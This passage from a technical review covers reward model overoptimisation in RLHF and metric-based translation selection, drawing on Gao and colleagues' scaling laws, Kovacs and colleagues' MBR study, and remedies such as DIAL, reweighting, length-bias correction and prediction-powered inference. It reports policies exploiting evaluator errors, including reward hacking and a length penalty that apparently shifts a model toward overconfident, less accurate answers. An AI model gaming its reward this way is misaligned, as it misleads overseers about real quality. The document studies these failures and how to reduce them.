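Larger reward models had a smaller β with both methods. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so a larger model mainly made the peak later and higher. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 would raise the peak from 0.90 to 1.55.

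More training data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so the benefit came from new data rather than longer training.

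The researchers also compared starting policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. But the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the small reward model overestimated both policies' answers by almost the same amount. If better answers by themselves caused larger errors, the overestimate should have been greater for the larger policy. Two policy sizes are limited evidence, but the result suggests that the amount of optimisation mattered more than the quality of the answers.

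Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so d is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. At the same reward model score, reinforcement learning at first gave a lower true reward but eventually reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

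#### Interpreting the two constants

The small reward model's score rises roughly in a straight line, so Gao and colleagues treat the difference between its slope and α as the selection effect. They attribute β mostly to distribution shift. In the invented best-of-n example, the reward model overestimates quality by 1.6 at n = 148, with half coming from each error. At n = 60,000, it overestimates quality by about 3.3, with 1.3 coming from the selection effect and 2.0 from distribution shift.

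That division is an interpretation, not a measurement. With best-of-n, every answer still comes from the starting policy, which also wrote the reward model's training data, so the chosen answers are unfamiliar only because they are rare. Rare but very large errors could also make the best-of-n curve fall.

For reinforcement learning, a fall is harder to explain by chance errors. Take the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective, and let t be 1 divided by the price of moving, so that a larger t means stronger optimisation. As t increases,

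rate of change of average true quality = covariance of reward and true quality

where the covariance is taken over the current policy's answers to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. True quality peaks when this covariance reaches zero. Beyond that point, the answers with higher rewards tend to be the worse ones, even when both come from the same policy.

If the errors start out independent of quality, they stay independent under this policy, so the covariance equals the variance of quality, which is never negative. In this ideal case, true quality can therefore fall only if the errors depend on quality, for example because the reward model overrates a certain kind of bad answer. Gao and colleagues did not report on-policy accuracy, which would have tested this in a real policy.

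#### What a synthetic judge leaves out

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small reward model chose "A sponge", the correct answer. With n between 100 and 1,000, it chose a confused description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the judge scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes. The judge also scored this wrong answer above the sponge, at 0.55 to 0.48.

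The experiment therefore measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, rather than how far either departs from what people want. The large model's choices are consistent, but they may contain errors. A small model trained on those choices can learn the same errors, which the experiment then counts as true reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labellers can also choose answers that only appear to be good, which would add a source of overoptimisation that their design leaves out.

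### Later tests of the formulas

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct alignment, which trains an implicit reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. The results support the general pattern, in which quality rises and then falls, more than they support either formula.

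The formula used to calculate d for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1) / n, gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). The bound can be far above the actual divergence when a policy often produces the same outputs. For a policy with only two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

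Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the simple rule about data that Gao and colleagues had not found. They first derived a limit on the average gain in true reward. If the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. The limit is therefore close to the best value one could expect among 2pM random draws. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. Once K exceeds the second term, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit.

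To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and found the n that gave the highest true reward. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from √(log M). For the two larger reward models trained on noiseless labels, however, the statistical test favoured √(log M) over log M.

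Either way, the returns from more data shrink quickly. However, the researchers increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The curve may partly measure the benefit of more varied prompts.

The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. This makes the labels more like human judgments, but random noise does not imitate a bias that most people share. The researchers chose or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written rather than training a policy, and they left human preferences and policy training to future work.

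### Using a metric to choose translations

When a translation system chooses among its own candidates with a metric that needs no reference, it is using best-of-n selection, which translation researchers also call reranking. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes the same kind of choice possible with a metric that needs a reference, by letting the candidates serve as references for one another. It chooses the candidate y with the highest

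average of metric(y, y′) over all candidates y′

Comparing each of 128 candidates with the full set takes 16,384 comparisons per sentence. The winner is the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others, as measured by the metric, so a mistake that many candidates share may lower its score only slightly.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested these methods in 14 language pairs, with 128 candidates per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable next word or word fragment at each step without using a metric. The table gives some of the average scores.

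| How the system chose its translation | MetricX-23 (lower is better) | xCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX-23 | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MBR with xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |

Each metric gave its best score to the translations it had helped to choose. MetricX-23 and xCOMET-XXL also each scored the translations chosen with the other well above the greedy translations. Some researchers had assumed that they could evaluate MBR decoding fairly with a metric other than the one used to choose the translations. By that test, choosing with MetricX-23 looks successful, because it raises the xCOMET-XXL score by 3.2 points.

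Human raters did not see the same improvement. They marked MQM errors in 400 source segments for each of six language pairs, with one rater judging all versions of a segment. Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in a few cases it was significantly worse. The next table gives average penalties for two language pairs, by type of text. Lower penalties are better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from greedy decoding.

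| Type of text | Greedy | MetricX-23 | xCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.52 | 1.99 |
| English to German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
| English to German, social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 5.43* | 2.97 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.36 |
| Chinese to English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93* | 2.83* | 2.45 |
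| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60* | 2.28 | 2.01 |

All four significant differences favour greedy decoding. Most of the others are too small to interpret, especially with only one rater per translation. Little evidence suggests that unfamiliar types of text were the problem. The metrics' training data contained little speech or social media, but translations chosen with MetricX-23 had slightly lower penalties than the greedy ones on both. Their penalties were much higher than the greedy ones' on German news.

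In the Chinese reviews, choosing translations with MetricX-23 reduced the average fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the average accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Choosing with either MetricX-23 or xCOMET-XXL gave a fluent translation that wrongly said the item was out of stock. The rater gave it a penalty of 11, compared with 1 for the greedy translation. COMET-22 and a version of CometKiwi both scored this translation lower than the greedy one.

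Combining metrics that make different mistakes can offset their individual errors. When Kovacs and colleagues chose the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics, people rated it significantly better than the output of greedy decoding.

Later papers also study this problem. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls it metric interference, and *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) treats it as a form of overfitting.

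### Better translations and selected translations

In the study by Kovacs and colleagues, the greedy translations and those selected using MetricX-23 came from the same model and source texts. People rated the two sets about equally good or preferred the greedy one, yet MetricX-23 gave the selected translations less than half the penalty it gave the greedy ones. Because the selected translations were no better, the error came from selection rather than from high quality. Selection probably also caused the error in the 2025 WMT contest's automatic ranking.

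The quality of the translations still affects how much harm selection does. Freitag et al. (2022, 2023) and Tomani et al. (2023) had found that people preferred translations chosen with a metric to those produced by greedy decoding. Kovacs et al. suggest that those gains came from fluency and style, which newer models already handle well. The selection effect formula supports part of this explanation.

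| Standard deviation of quality among candidates | Expected gain in score | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

If a better system writes candidates that are closer in quality, the metric's score still rises by almost as much, but the real gain falls by about two-thirds. The metric's errors are the same size in both rows, but they matter more in the second because the candidates differ less in real quality. Range restriction lowers a correlation for the same reason. The comparison between the older and newer studies is not controlled, however, because they also used different models and references.

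Under the formula, selection never makes translations worse than the average candidate, and the study does not show that this happened. Greedy decoding usually produces a better translation than a random candidate, so a selected translation could be better than the average candidate and still be worse than the greedy one. The study included no human ratings of randomly chosen candidates, which would have settled the question. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, measured every gain relative to the starting policy's average answer, so the falls they observed after the peak were real losses caused by further optimisation.

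Those losses also limit what their curves can show about better outputs. The distance d measures how much the outputs have changed, whether or not they have improved. The outputs improve as they move away from the starting policy until the peak, then get worse while the evaluator's overestimate continues to grow. The evaluator therefore makes its largest errors on outputs that are worse than some it judged earlier.

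Kovacs and colleagues published their data, so a researcher could test the effects of quality and selection separately. Their raters scored up to 15 translations of each segment, and any given metric had selected only one or two of them. The researcher could first run a matched-gap test on pairs in which the metric had selected neither translation, then a second test on pairs with the same gaps in which it had selected one. If the metric's accuracy dropped only in the second test, selection would be the cause. Both tests would be noisy because only one rater scored each segment.

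## Attempts to repair or update the evaluator

A repair that restores an evaluator's accuracy is also evidence of what had gone wrong. But most repairs change several things at once, so the strength of that evidence depends on what the researchers held constant.

### New labels for current outputs

The most direct repair is to have people compare the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on their choices. Anthropic did this about once a week in 2022, and Meta collected successive batches of preference data for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) gives distribution shift as the reason, citing the Llama 2 report. Meta also worked in rounds for Llama 3. According to Ackermann and colleagues, these rounds combined selecting the best answers, fine-tuning, and training directly on preference pairs.

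Controlled comparisons are better evidence of how much accuracy new labels restore than a laboratory's decision to collect them, because each new batch also makes the dataset larger. Anthropic held the number of comparisons constant and still got a better policy from newer replies. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training the reward model on the policy's own answers recovered 42 to 72% of its lost accuracy, and closer pairs probably account for the rest of the loss.

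Each new label is also less informative when the answers are close in quality. If 75% of raters prefer the better answer, a majority vote of nine raters identifies it about 95% of the time. If only 60% prefer it, reaching the same accuracy takes about 65 raters. Lang and colleagues add that collecting labels repeatedly makes the system harder to optimise, and that maintaining data quality over a long period takes a lot of work. They and others have therefore looked for ways to update a reward model without new human labels.

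### Learning from unlabelled outputs

Lang and colleagues first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. They then retrain the reward model using the policy's answers and use it to train a new policy. They tested two versions of this method on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta.

One version trains the reward model to represent two answers to the same prompt similarly, assuming that they differ only superficially. This assumption is odd because a reward model has to distinguish between such answers.

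The other version creates artificial preference pairs. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, the method takes the preferred answer from that group and the rejected one from the rest. Otherwise it skips the prompt. Agreement is a reasonable sign that an answer to a factual question is correct, but answers to open-ended prompts rarely agree, so the method skips many of the prompts for which people's preferences matter most.

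The table compares ways of producing the artificial labels. Accuracy is the percentage of these labels that match the choices of a simulated annotator, a language model prompted to imitate human raters. The win rate is how often that annotator prefers the final policy's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Without retraining the reward model, the win rate was 46.8%.

| Source of the artificial labels | Accuracy | Win rate |
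|---|---|---|
| The policy judges a pair of its own answers | 52% | 46.0% |
| The old reward model judges a pair | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, only prompts with enough agreement | 59% | 50.2% |

The old reward model's labels contain no new information about people's preferences, yet retraining on them raised the win rate by 2.1 points. More than half of the best method's 3.4-point gain could therefore come from the extra round of training or from chance. The preferred answers in the artificial pairs were also longer than the rejected ones (510 characters versus 449), so the retrained reward model may have learned to favour longer answers.

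Human raters preferred the new policy's answers to the reference answers 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary RLHF policy. With 805 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the ordinary policy's figure came from an earlier study. Lang and colleagues did not measure whether the retrained reward model ranked the policy's answers more accurately, so their results provide little evidence about the cause of the original errors.

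Wu and Choudhury (2025) measured accuracy in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. Their method, DIAL, trains a reward model on labelled pairs from one kind of text (the source) and unlabelled answers from another (the target). The reward model represents each answer as a vector. A small second network, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the source and target vectors, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce this distance while the reward model continues to learn from the source labels. If this succeeds, good target answers end up near good source answers and receive similar rewards.

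Wu and Choudhury also give an upper limit on the error:

target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) × Wasserstein distance

where K is the fastest rate at which the reward can change from one answer to another. In the theorem, the distance is between distributions of single answers, but a reward model's error also depends on how the answers are paired. Suppose four answers have true quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a reward model swaps the middle two. It orders both pairs correctly if 1 is paired with 3 and 2 with 4. If 1 is paired with 4 and 2 with 3, it gets the closer pair wrong, although the answers are the same and the distance is zero. The limit as stated therefore requires similar pairing in the source and target data, which rules out the closer pairs that cause range restriction.

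The experiments used Gemma-2b, a small Google model. The table's last column shows how much of the gap DIAL closed between a reward model trained only on source labels and one trained on target labels. Some of these figures are averages over several datasets or languages.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62% | 66% | 66% | All |
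| Formal rewrites to the original internet posts | 67% | 70% | 73% | Just over half |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 85% | 92% | 100% | About half |
| Fragments of student essays to whole essays (Spearman correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 | About a seventh |

Translating or rewriting an answer should not change its quality much, so the first two rows are good evidence that unfamiliar text had lowered accuracy and that adaptation restored some of it. A gain from DIAL isn't always evidence of distribution shift, though. In the third row, the ten examples came from the same dataset as the target, so the evaluator had lacked labels. In the last row, DIAL closed little of the gap, and a simpler baseline did slightly better on the same measure.

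None of these four tests concerns better outputs. In a separate experiment with PPO, Wu and Choudhury adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers after every pass through the data. The task was to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous and to refuse harmful ones. The policy improved faster and did better on new prompts than with a fixed reward model, so adaptation can help while a policy is changing.

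DIAL can also match correct answers in one dataset with incorrect answers in the other. Wu and Choudhury give the example of finding the odd one out. In the source data the odd item is a vegetable among fruits, and in the target data it is a fruit among vegetables. The model could align the source's fruits with the target's vegetables, as intended, but it could also align fruits with fruits and learn to pick whatever is not a fruit. The two sets of vectors would then match perfectly, but every target answer would be wrong.

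### Reweighting old comparisons

The method that Ackermann and colleagues propose uses neither new labels nor new answers to train the reward model. It gives more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. If a certain kind of pair makes up 1% of the old data but would make up 20% of pairs from the current policy, each such pair counts 20 times. The new loss is

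L_new(θ) = average over old pairs of w(x, a, b) × loss(x, a, b; θ)

w(x, a, b) = [π_new(a | x) × π_new(b | x)] / [π_old(a | x) × π_old(b | x)]

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the old and current policies give to an answer. The human label does not appear in the weight because people's preference between two given answers does not depend on which policy wrote them. With unlimited data, minimising this loss finds the best reward model for the current policy's answers.

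With limited data, the weights can be very unequal. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), so small changes compound. Suppose each pair contains two 50-token answers. If the current policy makes every token in one pair 10% more likely, that pair's weight is 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800. If it makes every token in another pair 10% less likely, that pair's weight is about 0.00003. The first pair then counts about 500 million times as much as the second, and a single mistaken label on it could determine what the reward model learns.

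The paper's upper bound on the error from finite data grows in proportion to the maximum weight, W. One term in this bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a maximum weight of 100 would take 10,000 times as much data. The correction is therefore least reliable when the policy has changed most, which is also when it is most needed.

To reduce this instability, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language model experiments. That turns 13,800 into 1.01 and 0.00003 into 0.99, so the two pairs in the example would count almost equally. The method also retrains the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, and each time makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.

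The table shows the percentage of answers that a large reward model preferred to the dataset's reference answers. The same model supplied the training labels. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. "Artificial labels" is the researchers' own version of Lang and colleagues' second method.

| Policy and task | Ordinary RLHF | DPO | Artificial labels | Corrected, three rounds |
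|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 43.7 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 76.1 | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 64.8 | Not tested | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 70.3 | Not tested | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 12.4 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 67.6 | 60.8 | 69.5 |

The corrected method did best in every row, although only the first row averages several runs. The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. When OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgments, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The artificial labels did worse than ordinary RLHF in three of four comparisons. This adds to the doubts about them, though a reimplementation may differ from the original.

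However, most of the gain may not come from the weights. In a single run on summaries, ordinary RLHF reached a win rate of 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model gave about two-thirds of that improvement, reaching 67.5%. Weakening the KL penalty alone did not match the full method. Stronger weighting did not clearly help either. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%.

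A useful further test would be to retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with equal weights. Retraining could improve the results without correcting for distribution shift, because even a slight change in the reward model's errors would remove some of the mistakes the policy had learned to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues measured the reward model's on-policy accuracy only in their small simulation, where they used the full weights and accuracy recovered. The language model results show that the whole procedure works well when a model judges the outputs, but they don't show that restored accuracy is the reason.

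### Correcting a known bias

Developers often know of a particular error, such as a reward model's preference for long answers, and try to remove it. A common method fits a line that predicts the reward from length and other features on a fixed set of answers, then subtracts the part due to length:

corrected reward = reward − g × length

where g is the fitted slope. On those same answers, the slope for length is then zero by construction.

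Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this check can miss serious failures. A policy trained with the corrected reward writes different answers and may exploit another feature instead. They classify the outcomes by whether the policy's true quality changes and whether another unwanted feature changes on average. The table leaves out cases where quality stays the same.

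| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

The main theorem shows that training can lead to any of the four outcomes in the table, depending on the starting policy, even when the reward model, the correction, the true reward, the fixed set of answers and β are all held constant. Any score calculated on the fixed answers is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward.

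For example, suppose the reward is length + 0.6 × confidence, both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, and β is 1. If the two features are uncorrelated in the starting policy's answers, training raises average confidence by 0.6, with or without the length correction. If their correlation is −0.5, the original reward raises confidence by only 0.1, because the push towards longer answers also lowers confidence. Correcting for length removes that push, so confidence rises by 0.6. The fixed answers look the same in both cases because neither starting policy produced them.

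The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, and its proof uses a similar example with normal distributions. The theorem shows that a test on fixed answers cannot guarantee success, but it does not show how often corrections fail in practice.

A second theorem states that data from the policies trained before and after the correction can distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the data include the average quality and feature values that define each outcome. The theorem also requires a list of unwanted features that do not duplicate one another and the true reward on the trained policies' answers, which is harder to obtain.

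Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with different penalties for length. The strongest penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170 and left accuracy on a multiple-choice test unchanged. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. That doesn't prove that a reward for confidence caused the loss of accuracy, because the model may also have answered worse because it learned to write less.

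They also tested an existing length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. A pooled correlation can hide what happens among answers to one prompt, as it does for translation metrics.

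None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to establish success by their definition. They recommend the following checks:

- Use the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, and measure the quality of the resulting answers.
- Report changes in other features, at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
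- Report the scale of the rewards before and after the correction, because larger rewards have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

These checks can find substitution only among measured features. The definition is also strict, because any change in another unwanted feature counts against a correction, even an improvement.

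### A few human ratings with many automatic scores

Another approach leaves the evaluator's errors in place and uses human ratings to estimate them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to comparisons between translation systems. People rate both systems' translations of a few segments, and a metric scores their translations of many more. The estimated difference in quality between the systems is

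average human difference on rated segments + λ × (average metric difference on unrated segments − average metric difference on rated segments)

where λ sets how much the metric counts.

Suppose people rate 100 segments and prefer system A to system B by an average of 1.0 point. The metric scores A higher by an average of 3.0 points on those segments and 2.6 points on 1,900 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.0 + (2.6 − 3.0), or 0.6. The metric greatly exaggerates A's lead, but the exaggeration cancels out in the subtraction. The remaining −0.4 adjusts for the rated segments being a little more favourable to A than the rest.

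The best λ depends on how well the metric predicts human differences from segment to segment. If these differences have standard deviations of 10 points for people and 12 for the metric, with a correlation of 0.6, the best λ is about 0.47. The estimate becomes 0.81, and its standard error falls from 1.0 to 0.81. Getting the same precision from human ratings alone would take 152 segments.

If the rated segments are a random sample of all segments, the estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even if the metric favours one system. With such a sample, the method could have corrected the average error in the metrics' scores for Shy-hunyuan-MT in 2025. The contest's organisers instead chose texts on which the systems differed most, so an estimate based on those ratings would apply only to similar texts. Any bias the human raters share also remains in the estimate.

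When unrated segments far outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is approximately the squared correlation between human and metric differences. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the ratings, and one of 0.7 saves 49%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi average this share over all pairs of systems to compare metrics, and call it the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. On six WMT datasets, the ratio distinguished between metrics more clearly and ranked them more consistently than existing measures of system-level agreement. It also closely tracked the savings they found when they repeatedly sampled the ratings.

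Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so the ratio does not measure agreement. A metric that consistently scored the worse translation higher could save as many ratings as one that scored the better translation higher. Comparing two systems on the same segments was generally more efficient than using different segments for each. For small samples, where the usual normal approximation may fail, Gao, Sicilia and Shi also provide a permutation test, though it assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed.

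Noise in the human ratings limits the savings. Even a perfect metric can save a share no higher than the reliability of the rated differences, so with a reliability of 0.20 it can save at most 20%.

Dorner and colleagues proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge model is no more accurate than the model it assesses, combining its judgments with correct labels can reduce the number of labels needed by at most about half. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge wrongly assesses 10 of the 100 answers. The judge saves the most labels if all 10 mistakes are correct answers marked as wrong. It then marks 20 answers as wrong, and only half of them are. The squared correlation between its marks and the truth is 0.44, so it saves 44% of the labels. A judge that made only two such mistakes would save 81%.

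This limit is a particular problem for the strongest models, because a more accurate judge may not exist. It concerns the estimated accuracy of a single model, so it does not apply directly to differences between two translation systems on a graded scale. A judge can also exceed the limit if it checks answers better than the model it evaluates produces them.

### Which remedy addresses which cause

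| Remedy | Cause it can address | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New human labels on current outputs | Distribution shift and the selection effect | Errors that raters share |
| Adaptation to unlabelled outputs | Distribution shift, if the old preferences still apply | Preferences that the old labels do not reveal |
| Reweighted old comparisons | Distribution shift, if the old data contain similar outputs | Errors on outputs the old policy almost never wrote |
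| Bias correction | One known error | Errors related to other features |
| Human ratings combined with automatic scores | Biased average scores, including those due to selection | Errors on single outputs and errors that raters share |

None of these remedies helps much when the outputs are too close in quality for the available ratings to separate. In the example with systems A and B, the final estimate was 0.81 points with a standard error of 0.81, so it was still unclear which system was better. If the true difference is 0.8 points, detecting it with 80% probability takes about 1,200 human-rated segments, or about 780 with unlimited automatic scores from the metric. If the true difference is 0.4 points, the numbers rise to about 4,900 and 3,100.

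Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of ratings needed, while the metric saves about a third of them in either case. Harder test texts can widen the difference, but the result may not hold for the texts a developer cares about.
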